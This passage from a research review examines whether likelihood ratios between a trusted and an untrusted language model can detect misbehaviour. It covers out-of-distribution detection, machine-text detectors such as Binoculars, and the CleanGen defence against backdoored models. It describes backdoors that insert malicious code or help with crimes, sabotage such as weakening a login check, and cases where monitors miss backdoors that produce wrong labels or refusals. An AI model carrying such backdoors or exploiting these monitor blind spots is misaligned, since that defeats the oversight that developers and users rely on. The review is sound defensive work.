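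Their score is the model's surprisal minus the compressed size, both in bits per dimension. Suppose a house number has a surprisal of 2.4 under the model and compresses to 1.8, while a photograph has a surprisal of 3.5 and compresses to 4.2. The scores are 0.6 and −0.7, so the house number now looks more foreign. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a program that stores an input in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−L. The compressor therefore acts as a second, very general model that needs no training.

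With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less with outside images that resembled the training data. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with another model, PixelCNN++. On TinyImageNet, another set of varied photographs, the correction lowered PixelCNN++'s AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589.

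A text monitor could use a compressor instead of a second language model to discount repetitive replies. But the compressor would not help with the capability gap, since it would not recognise a name like "Vault" either.

### Every ratio assumes something about the unknown source

Zhang and Wischik's main contribution is to show that these methods are versions of one method. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the optimal test compares likelihoods under the foreign and home distributions. We usually don't know the foreign distribution, so each method substitutes a proxy based on a guess about what foreign data look like.

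| Method | Proxy for the foreign distribution |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | A constant: every possible input is equally probable |
| Ren and colleagues | Home data with its distinctive patterns scrambled |
| Serrà and colleagues | Anything a general-purpose compressor can store in few bits |

On this view, likelihood alone is already a ratio, but with a poor proxy for the missing distribution. In monitoring, the trusted model represents normal text, and the missing distribution is misbehaviour. Monitoring with only the trusted model's perplexity amounts to assuming that misbehaviour could be any string of tokens. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so perplexity is best suited to finding gibberish. The log-likelihood ratio uses the untrusted model as the proxy, which amounts to assuming that misbehaviour is something the untrusted model is likely to write. That is a much better guess,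 although the untrusted model is also likely to write good answers.

Zhang and Wischik leave open which proxies work against many different foreign sources. They suspect that real data from elsewhere make a better proxy than altered home data because the real data overlap more with the foreign data used in tests.

### A base model as the proxy

For language models, a good proxy may already exist. Developers usually start from a base model, trained on a huge range of text, and fine-tune it on a narrower collection. Zhang and colleagues use the base model as the proxy and score a text by

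log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

A high score means that the text is probably foreign. If a company has fine-tuned a model on legal documents, for example, a new legal document should be more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the base model, while a recipe should not be. The assumption is that foreign text is at least ordinary human language, which is far narrower than all possible strings. (The same pair of models can also help investigators look for behaviour that training put there, which is a different task.)

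Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models only on the home data. This table gives the AUROC for the Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

| Home data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (short passages for testing inference) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
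| ROSTD (requests to a digital assistant) | Requests outside its range | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS (five kinds of request) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (150 kinds of request) | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron (legitimate email) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| LingSpam (legitimate email) | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| SpamAssassin (legitimate email) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
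| SMS (legitimate text messages) | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that the film-review sentence had the higher likelihood in about 99% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the much greater length of the newsgroup posts. Perplexity corrects for length, and they did not test it separately, so the contrast between 0.008 and 1.000 is weak evidence against it. The task was also easy, as an earlier method that compares a model's internal representations of texts reached 1.000 on the same pair of datasets.

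Requests to digital assistants are a harder test because the home and foreign texts differ in topic but little in style. The ratio still beat likelihood on all three collections. On CLINC150, however, catching 95% of the foreign requests meant flagging 38% of the home ones. A method that also used the labels of the 150 categories flagged only 9% of the home requests at the same catch rate.

Likelihood alone did better than the likelihood ratio on spam text messages. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such text breaks the assumption that foreign data are natural language. A misspelling is improbable under both models, so the ratio largely cancels the signal that would identify the spam. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model did even worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, with an AUROC of 0.810. Fine-tuning the proxy raised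 the smaller model's AUROC to 1.000, but this required examples of the spam they were trying to detect. The improvement fits Zhang and Wischik's view that the choice of proxy matters most.

Monitoring is less prone to this failure. An untrusted model that deliberately writes garbled text usually assigns it a high probability, so its likelihood still differs from the trusted model's.

### Scoring answers the model wrote

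In those experiments, neither model had written the text. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to monitoring, in which specialised models answered questions from inside and outside their fields. The aim was to recognise the outside questions, partly from the strange answers they produce. For example, MetaMath, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, tends to treat everything as arithmetic. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of states have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

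The researchers calculated the base-over-fine-tuned ratio for the question, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC for three 7-billion-parameter models. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Model and home questions | Foreign questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
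|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, mathematics | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath, mathematics | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| law-chat, legal cases | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| law-chat, legal cases | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| medicine-chat, medical research | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| medicine-chat, medical research | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

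In Zhang and colleagues' results, the answer-only ratio did best only for law-chat, which does not support their conclusion that it consistently does best. The ratio for the answer given the question did better for MetaMath, and the ratio for the question alone did better for medicine-chat. In one test with a larger MetaMath model, the answer-only ratio scored 0.496, no better than chance. It is still the safest of the four, because each of the others sometimes ranks cases backwards.

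The last column matters most for monitoring, since a monitor normally scores a reply given its prompt. But a monitor's ratio has the opposite sign: it treats a reply as suspicious when the model that wrote it gives it much more probability than the other model does, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat an answer as foreign when the base model's probability is relatively high. A monitor that used the base model as its trusted model would tend to flag MetaMath's competent mathematics and pass its confused answers about power plants. With law-chat, the same monitor would flag the answers to foreign questions almost perfectly, because reversing the ratio turns an AUROC of 0.005 into 0.995. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the result reverses for law-chat, though the lengths of the answers may contribute, since these ratios are totals. A developer therefore cannot assume that a high ratio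 means the same thing for two different models.

### What surprisal responds to besides malice

Companies already use surprisal to look for misbehaviour by people. In insider-threat detection, software scores each employee's daily activity and flags unusual days, when someone might be copying confidential files before leaving the company. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a detector of this kind using simulated workplace logs with scripted incidents. The detector was an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the records of workers with no recorded misuse. It scored each day by the average surprisal of that day's record, written out as text.

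Each record begins with a profile (the date, the worker's place in the organisation and some personality scores) and then lists what the worker did. Angdembay calculated the score with and without the profile tokens and compared days of misuse with normal days in two ways.

| Tokens counted | AUROC against everyone's normal days | AUROC against the same worker's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
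| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile tokens were nearly useless for finding misuse, but they added enough surprisal to the average to hide much of the signal in the behaviour. Leaving them out improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

This did not remove the profile's influence, because the model still read it before predicting the behaviour. Angdembay replaced the profile on each day of misuse with another worker's and left the recorded actions unchanged. The average surprisal of those actions rose by 0.15 nats per token, so the same behaviour can look more or less suspicious depending on whose profile the model reads. The base model's surprisal hardly changed, so subtracting it would not have removed the increase.

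An AI agent's transcript mixes the agent's decisions with material it did not choose, such as file names, customer details and the output of other programs. A monitor should probably score only the tokens the agent chose and compare those scores with scores from other work on the same kind of task. Even then, an unfamiliar setting could raise the surprisal of ordinary actions.

### Foreign text and harmful text

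The larger problem with applying this research to monitoring is that it detects foreign sources, but harmful text can also come from familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulates a perfect detector, using the known labels of 27 foreign datasets to reject every foreign image and accept every familiar one. The detector still lets through familiar images that the image classifier gets wrong, and it rejects foreign images that the classifier would have got right. The paper warns that excellent detection results can give a false sense of safety.

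Some researchers treat harmful prompts as departures from typical safe ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that likelihood ratios between base and fine-tuned models take too much computation and assume that the base model covers every anomaly. Their detector learns only from safe prompts. It converts each prompt into numerical vectors that represent its meaning and checks whether they lie near those of the safe examples. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, it caught 95% of the offensive prompts and flagged 2% of the safe ones, whereas the best specialised safety model they compared flagged 75% of the safe ones.

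However, the safe prompts in that test came from the same instruction datasets the detector had learned from, and the harmful ones came from elsewhere, so the detector could have separated them partly by style. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes near cases, such as an unseen breed of dog, from fine-grained ones, such as two medical conditions that look alike. Sabotage by a capable model would often be fine-grained. If an untrusted coding assistant quietly weakens a login check, its output is still ordinary code about logins, and a detector of unfamiliar text would probably accept it. None of Zhang and colleagues' experiments keeps the topic and style fixed while changing only whether the text is harmful.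 Their spam tests come closest, and the ratio had mixed results on them.

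## What does the detection of machine-written text show?

Researchers have tested two-model scores most thoroughly as a way to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The best-known method, Binoculars, was very accurate on ChatGPT's writing in 2024 but is much less accurate on recent benchmarks. We can't infer from either result how well a monitor would work, because a monitor reads only machine-written text. Binoculars' adjustment for how predictable a text should be is still worth using in a monitor.

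### How Binoculars works

Language models tend to write text that is also probable under other language models, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But perplexity also depends on the request, which a detector usually doesn't have. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after a reply in which GPT-4 described a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the request, that combination of words is improbable, so the reply has high perplexity and a detector that uses only perplexity would attribute it to a person.

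Binoculars corrects for this using two openly available models, the base model Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The calculation has three steps.

1. Falcon-7B-Instruct reads the text, and the method averages the surprisal of the tokens. This is the log-perplexity.
2. At each position, Falcon-7B gives a probability to every possible next token. The method works out how surprising those tokens would be to Falcon-7B-Instruct on average, weighted by Falcon-7B's probabilities. The average over all positions is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity.
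3. The method divides the first number by the second.

Suppose only three words could come next (the probabilities are invented).

| Next word | Falcon-7B's probability | Falcon-7B-Instruct's probability | Surprisal under Falcon-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| his | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The expected surprisal is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 1.08 nats. The actual surprisal is well below this if the text continues with "the" (0.51 nats) and well above it if the text continues with "his".

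The capybara reply had a high log-perplexity of 2.20 but a Binoculars score of only 0.73. That implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0, so the reply was much less surprising than the models' own predictions were in the same context. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, so it classified this one correctly.

A score of 1 means that the writer's choices were about as surprising as random draws from Falcon-7B. Human writing averages about 1, and sequences of random tokens average 1.35. Text from chat models scores lower, probably because these models pick likely words more consistently than random draws from a base model would. This would also explain why text from base models is harder to detect. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.90 for the chat version of Mistral and 0.70 for the base version.

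When Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B in both roles instead of two different models, the results were slightly worse but still competitive. The denominator in that case is just the model's own uncertainty. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing actual surprisal with expected surprisal, and only a little from disagreement between two models.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT makes almost the same comparison by subtraction. A sampling model proposes alternative tokens at each position, given the real text up to that point, and a scoring model calculates the log-likelihood of the real text and the alternatives. To get the score, Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the alternatives' average log-likelihood from the real text's, then divides the result by the alternatives' standard deviation. According to *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the usual set-up for text from closed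 models uses GPT-J-6B as the sampling model and GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model.

The alternatives' average surprisal is cross-perplexity in another form. Suppose a 100-token reply has a total surprisal of 220 nats, and the alternatives average 300 nats with a standard deviation of 20. Fast-DetectGPT's score is (300 − 220)/20, or 4, and the Binoculars score is 220/300, or about 0.73.

### From the 2024 headline to the 2026 benchmarks

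Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any of it. The test covered news articles, stories and student essays. Perplexity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three, so normalising it made little difference by that measure. Normalising helped more at the strict threshold, where perplexity alone caught 65–86% of the machine text and Binoculars caught 93–98%.

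The 0.01% false-positive rate is uncertain because the news collection had 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article. In effect, the result is for a threshold at which the detector flags none of them. At that threshold, its true false-positive rate could still be around 0.1%.

Binoculars' detection rate for GPT-4 also fell quickly. With its standard threshold, Binoculars caught about 90% of the GPT-4 replies in a 2023 dataset. When Hans and colleagues collected new replies in March 2024, it caught only 54 of 129 (42%) from GPT-4, though it caught 125 of 129 from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

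Three papers from 2026 show the current state of the method. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) used two existing collections: RAID, which covers eight kinds of writing, and EvoBench, which follows successive versions of commercial models. Liu and colleagues used a broader selection from RAID that includes base-model output and deliberately altered text. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new collection in eight languages, with text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max.

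| Test | Measure | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, seven chat models | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| RAID, seven chat models | Caught at 5% false positives | 37% | 25% | 84% |
| EvoBench | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| EvoBench | Caught at 5% false positives | 33% | 30% | 93% |
| RAID, eleven models | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| RAID, eleven models | Caught at 0.1% false positives | 36% | 0.4% | 55% |
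| DetectRL-X | F1 at 1% false positives | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

F1 combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wu and colleagues average the F1 scores for human and machine text, so a detector that labelled every text human would score 0.33 on a balanced test. Binoculars ranked sixth of the twelve detectors they compared.

The exact level of performance depends on which texts are tested and on the set-up. On EvoBench, for example, Liu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for Binoculars on four families of commercial models, compared with an average of 0.73 in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Rewriting machine text also makes it harder to detect, which lowers some of these averages. But Binoculars had an F1 of only 0.60 on DetectRL-X at a 1% false positive rate, even on text like the examples used to set its threshold.

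The trained detectors in the last column learned from labelled examples of human and machine text. This gives them an advantage that a monitor looking for unknown misbehaviour wouldn't have, particularly in Liu and colleagues' test, where the training examples also came from RAID.

Jiang and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the value of normalising. On EvoBench, plain likelihood had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.82 against 0.73) and caught more of the machine text at a 5% false-positive rate (49% against 33%). On RAID, plain likelihood again had the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.72), but at the same false-positive rate it caught only 8% of the machine text, while Binoculars caught 37%.

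### Small models or matched models?

Two findings about which models to use seem to conflict. Hans and colleagues say that Binoculars works best when its two models are very close in performance. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) found that small models detect other models' text better than large ones do. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M had an AUROC of 0.81, while OPT-6.7B, with over 50 times as many parameters, had 0.58. GPT-J-6B had 0.45, which means it ranked human text as more machine-like than ChatGPT's slightly more often than not.

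Mireshghallah and colleagues used a score called curvature, which needs only one scoring model. A separate program replaces some of the words in a text to make many slightly different versions. The score is the original's log-likelihood minus the average log-likelihood of the altered versions. These changes tend to lower the likelihood of machine-written text more than that of human text, because the machine's words were already close to the ones the scoring model gives the highest probability.

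One study compared 23 detecting models on text from 15 others and found that smaller models were better detectors. The proposed explanation is that a large model predicts human text well, so it often gives that text as much probability as it gives another model's output. A small model predicts human text badly but still gives a high likelihood to text from models of its own size or larger, so the difference between human and machine text is clearer. Partly trained models also detected better than fully trained ones, which fits this explanation.

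The two findings are about gaps between different models. Mireshghallah and colleagues varied the size of one detecting model relative to the model that wrote the text. Hans and colleagues' advice is about the gap between two scoring models, both of which can be much weaker than the model that wrote the text. A pair of small, well-matched scoring models would fit both recommendations.

Results from Koike and colleagues suggest that the choice of score also matters. They ran several detectors on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using either a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters or a Pythia model with 160 million. This table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over abstracts, books, news and poetry. DetectGPT uses the curvature score.

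| Score | ChatGPT, 3 billion | ChatGPT, 160 million | GPT-4, 3 billion | GPT-4, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| DetectGPT | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT, which here used one model for both sampling and scoring, worked better with the small model, while Binoculars worked better with the larger pair. The Binoculars comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger pair combined a base model with its instruction-trained version, while the small pair was two base models. Hans and colleagues found that instruction-training one of the two models improved detection almost steadily.

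So the difference between the scores removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show how different the two scoring models should be. In their comparison, Hans and colleagues paired only models of the same size, such as two with 7 billion parameters or two with 13 billion, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the models become less similar.

The small-model result also doesn't support monitoring with a weak trusted model. Small models detected machine-written text well because they gave human writing a low likelihood, and a monitor doesn't have to rule out human writing. Small models gave a high average likelihood to text from larger ones, which is more relevant to monitoring. This suggests that a stronger model's ordinary prose need not be improbable under a weaker model, although an average can hide a few very improbable names or facts.

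Another approach makes the scoring model resemble the writer. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 conversations with the model whose text they wanted to detect. With the fine-tuned model as the scorer, the AUROC on GPT-4's answers to medical research questions was 0.98, compared with 0.82 for Fast-DetectGPT in its usual set-up. Some of that gain may come from starting with a different scoring model.

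A developer could fine-tune a trusted model on the untrusted model's outputs in the same way, which would narrow the capability gap. But if those outputs included misbehaviour, the trusted model might learn to assign it a high probability too.

### The link to membership inference

A membership-inference attack tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Koike and colleagues proved that the same likelihood ratio is ideal for this task and for detecting a model's writing, so they tried each field's methods on the other's problem. They ranked 15 methods on both tasks, and the rank correlation was 0.66 (1 would mean identical rankings). Among the ten methods that were best at membership inference, it was 0.78. Binoculars had the best average on both tasks.

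The correlation concerns rankings, and a method can rank first but still perform poorly. When Koike and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia passages had been in the training data of Pythia models, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.61 for the largest. They also note that their proof does not require performance on the two tasks to be correlated.

Koike and colleagues tested one of the membership methods, the plain log-likelihood ratio between a model and a smaller one, for text detection. They applied it to three large models, each paired with a smaller relative, such as Llama-2-70B-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter chat model. This closely resembles the monitoring setup. Across eight kinds of writing, the ratio's AUROC averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.98, while the large model's likelihood alone averaged 0.97.

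By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the best test for telling the two models' texts apart. The detector had to tell machine text from human text, so the result does not contradict the lemma. The smaller model probably shares much of the larger one's preference for machine-like wording, so subtracting its log-likelihood removes the difference that the detector needs.

Dividing surprisal by compressed file size fails in a similar way. It ranked tenth of 15 for membership inference but fourteenth for detecting machine text. Machine text is both less surprising and easier to compress than human text, so dividing one by the other cancels much of the difference. A good baseline should change with a text's topic and difficulty but not with the property being detected.

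The link to membership also explains some mistakes. Binoculars gives the United States Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Hans and colleagues tried 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written. A monitor that looks for surprising text would rate a memorised passage as unusually safe, even if quoting it were the problem.

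### What a monitor can use

The published false-positive rates measure how often a detector wrongly attributes human writing to a machine. A monitor's false positives are harmless machine outputs, and in these tests, flagging such outputs counts as correct. Binoculars flags low scores because machine text is unusually predictable, but a monitor would flag high scores, where the text is more surprising than expected.

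Binoculars flags text that scores low, whereas a monitor would flag text that scores high, so some of the detector's misses would become false alarms. The 75 GPT-4 replies that Binoculars missed in March 2024 all scored above its threshold of 0.901. A monitor with the same threshold would have flagged all 75, which were 58% of the GPT-4 replies tested. Hans and colleagues also found that Binoculars often mistook machine text in languages such as Urdu for human writing, which they attribute to the Falcon models' weakness in those languages. In a monitor, a trusted model with that weakness would raise false alarms because of the capability gap between it and the untrusted model.

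Changes in style seem to be less of a problem. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama model to write like a pirate, the share of its text that Binoculars missed rose by only one percentage point.

The normalisation carries over more easily. Suppose a story and a routine code fix both average 2.2 nats per token under the trusted model, so their perplexities are equal. If the expected surprisal is 3.0 for the story and 1.5 for the fix, their scores are 0.73 and 1.47, and only the fix looks unusual. A monitor can usually include the user's request when calculating both quantities, which avoids the capybara problem in its original form. Requests still differ in how many reasonable answers they allow, and the expected surprisal accounts for some of that variation.

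Averaging a score over a whole document dilutes the signal from a single harmful word, so a monitor would need to compare actual and expected surprisal over short passages or single tokens. The accuracy figures do not show how well that would work, because they are for whole documents and Binoculars becomes more accurate as texts get longer.

Jiang and colleagues' detector suggests another kind of ratio. It uses one model with two learned prompts, which are sets of numbers fed to the model ahead of the text. Training adjusts one prompt to make AI text more probable and the other to make human text more probable. The score is the text's log-likelihood with the AI prompt minus its log-likelihood with the human prompt.

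A monitor could use a trusted model in the same way, with one prompt for harmful outputs and one for harmless outputs. The same model would calculate both likelihoods, so a name it had rarely seen would be improbable under both prompts and would have little effect on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. Their training also needs labelled examples of each class, so someone would have to specify the misbehaviour in advance.

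## Does the signal catch backdoored outputs?

Comparing two models token by token removes most backdoored output when a clean model would almost never write the attacker's text. It is much less effective when the attacker wants an ordinary answer, such as a wrong label or a refusal. Most of the evidence comes from CleanGen, which corrects text instead of raising alarms. Its trusted models were about as capable as the untrusted ones, so a monitor with a much weaker trusted model may do worse.

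### How CleanGen works

As the untrusted model writes, CleanGen divides that model's probability for each token by the trusted model's. If this ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the trusted model's choice, and the untrusted model continues from the corrected text. In the password example, "plaintext" had a ratio of 150, so CleanGen would replace it. If the trusted model chose "a", the untrusted model might go on to write "a password manager".

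A ratio of 20 is a difference of 3.0 nats. Because the untrusted model's probability can't exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the trusted model gives more than 5%.

Checking every token separately would be slow, so the untrusted model writes four tokens at a time and the trusted model scores all four in one forward pass. If the second token fails the test, CleanGen keeps the first, replaces the second and discards the third and fourth, because they continue from the rejected token.

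Li and colleagues built the trusted model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples, of which 1,800 were conversations from the UltraChat dataset and 200 were examples of harmless behaviour. Using 1,000 or 3,000 examples instead made little difference, and no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time with either amount.

### Results on five backdoors

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which the model produces what the attacker wanted. Helpfulness is a score out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of general questions whose answers another language model grades.

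| What the backdoor does | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Helpfulness, before | Helpfulness, after | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises Joe Biden | 0.35 | 0.02 | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50× |
| Adds a line that prints "pwned!" to Python code | 0.45 | 0 | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30× |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.20 | 0 | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21× |
| Helps with a crime later in a conversation | 0.65 | 0.02 | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19× |
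| Helps with a crime in a single reply | 0.77 | 0.03 | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32× |

None of the five other defences in the comparison did as well on all five backdoors. The closest was fine-pruning, which removes some of a model's weights and then retrains it. It cut attack success rates to between 0 and 0.12, but helpfulness fell by about 0.9 to 2.3 points. Retraining on clean data alone preserved helpfulness, but the later-turn crime backdoor's success rate rose to 0.76.

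Replacing a few tokens can change a whole reply because the untrusted model continues from the text already there. One backdoored model gave instructions when asked how to steal money from a cash register. With CleanGen, its reply began with an apology and continued as a refusal.

The trusted model's choices can also introduce errors. When asked what a polygon is, the model with the McDonald's backdoor correctly described a closed figure made of straight lines, then mentioned the restaurant's logo. The CleanGen version left out the logo but said that polygons are made of "straight lines and closed curves", which is wrong. This is only one example, and the average helpfulness scores hardly changed.

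Attack success never exceeded 0.04 at any threshold Li and colleagues tried (ratios of 5, 10, 20 and 50). At a threshold of 50, CleanGen can only act on tokens to which the trusted model gives a probability of 2% or less. Most of the attackers' texts must therefore have contained at least one such token, which makes these backdoors easy to detect with the ratio.

### What the checking costs

The average slowdown was 1.30-fold. Counting model runs per token shows why a four-token look-ahead works well. With a look-ahead of k tokens, each round takes k runs of the untrusted model and one of the trusted model. If CleanGen replaces each token independently with probability q, a round adds (1 − (1 − q)^k)/q tokens to the reply on average. Li and colleagues measured q at 0.089, so a four-token round adds about 3.5 tokens for five runs, or 1.43 runs per token.

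| Look-ahead | Predicted slowdown | Measured average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.00× | 1.85× |
| 4 tokens | 1.43× | 1.30× |
| 20 tokens | 2.21× | 1.93× |

A short look-ahead needs too many runs of the trusted model, while a long one generates tokens that CleanGen later throws away. A monitor that only scores finished replies would avoid most of this extra computation, because it runs the trusted model just once per reply and never rewrites anything.

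### Why speculative decoding leaves the backdoor in place

Speculative decoding, one of the defences tested, also compares two models' probabilities but did not remove the backdoors. It is normally used to speed up text generation, with a small model drafting a few tokens and a larger model checking them all at once. Li and colleagues had the trusted model write the drafts and the backdoored model check them.

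The check divides the backdoored model's probability for a drafted token by the trusted model's. It accepts the token with a probability equal to that ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the backdoored model gives a higher probability than the trusted model does. This invented example has only two possible tokens.

| | Attacker's token | Safe token |
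|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Trusted model's probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the trusted model drafts it and the check accepts it | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the check draws it after a rejection | 0.89 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The final probabilities are exactly those of the backdoored model. Speculative decoding is designed this way so that users get the large model's output sooner but otherwise unchanged. It always keeps a drafted token with a high ratio, whereas CleanGen would discard the attacker's token because that token's ratio is 90.

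With speculative decoding, the attack success rates were 0.38, 0.46, 0.08, 0.85 and 0.74, in the order of the first table. In theory, speculative decoding should not have changed any of them. Li and colleagues do not explain why the McDonald's backdoor fell from 0.20 to 0.08 or why the later-turn crime backdoor rose from 0.65 to 0.85. Random sampling or software details may be responsible.

### Why counting suspicious tokens can mislead

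A monitor could apply CleanGen's test by counting the tokens in a reply whose ratio is at least 20, instead of replacing them. Li and colleagues found that, for four of the five backdoors, CleanGen typically replaced a larger share of tokens when the trigger was present, but for the code backdoor it replaced a much smaller share than in benign replies. A monitor that ranked replies by this count would have rated the backdoored code safer than ordinary output.

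Li and colleagues point out that the inserted line is only a small part of the program, which explains why the count barely rises but not why it falls below the benign level. Code may be more predictable than other text, which would explain the lower count. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of a small and a large model, meaningful differences were about half as common in code as in question answering.

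Replacement also lowers the count. If CleanGen replaces the first token of the malicious line, the untrusted model may never write the rest, so the whole line can add only one replacement. Even without replacement, the later tokens may look ordinary, because a trusted model can often predict the second half of a word from the first.

Suppose a 200-token chat reply contains eight tokens with high ratios, all harmless, while a 200-token program contains four, two of them from the attacker. An alarm based only on the count would rank the chat reply as more suspicious. Averaging the log ratios over the whole program would also dilute the signal. A better alarm would compare code only with other code and use the size and position of the high ratios as well as their number.

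Flagged harmless tokens are a problem for alarms in any case. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in benign replies. That rate is low for a system that corrects text, because a false alarm only swaps one plausible word for another, but a monitor's false alarm might stop a task or take a reviewer's time. If 2% of harmless tokens had a ratio of at least 20, a harmless 200-token reply would contain four such tokens on average. The stable helpfulness scores therefore don't show that CleanGen's test would make a precise alarm.

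### How weak and how clean must the trusted model be?

Li and colleagues describe the trusted model as less capable than the untrusted one, but they did not test a large gap in capability. They built trusted models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. The untrusted models came from the same families and all had 7 billion parameters. Attack success was at most 0.05 with each of the four trusted base models.

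The main results may come from a trusted model larger than the untrusted ones, since the attack success rates are identical to those for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, helpfulness rose above that of the undefended models in all five cases, for example from 5.02 to 5.51 for the code backdoor. A trusted model far weaker than the untrusted one would give low probabilities to many more good tokens and would probably lower helpfulness.

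The method still worked when the trusted model was not clean but had a different backdoor from the untrusted model, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues used each of three backdoored models as the trusted model for the other two. Attack success fell to zero in four of the six pairings and was 0.04 and 0.05 in the other two. They did not test pairings in which both models had the same backdoor.

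These six results concern only the untrusted model's backdoor. If a prompt triggered the trusted model's own backdoor, that model might give low probabilities to good tokens. A monitor would then raise false alarms, and CleanGen might insert text planted by the attacker who backdoored the trusted model.

### Later tests: unusual text and ordinary answers

Three later papers tested CleanGen against other backdoors. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that CleanGen removed every fixed payload but left attack success at 70–72% when the payload was a plausible wrong label. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that no attacks succeeded against CleanGen when the backdoor changed a reply's sentiment, but 11–67% did when the backdoor made the model refuse a request. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), CleanGen reduced attack success to zero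 in all three tests, with a clean trusted model fine-tuned for the same task.

The wrong labels resemble the dishonest "safe" in the code-review example. CleanGen will never replace a wrong label if the trusted model gives it a probability above 5%. A threshold low enough to catch such a label would also flag many correct answers.

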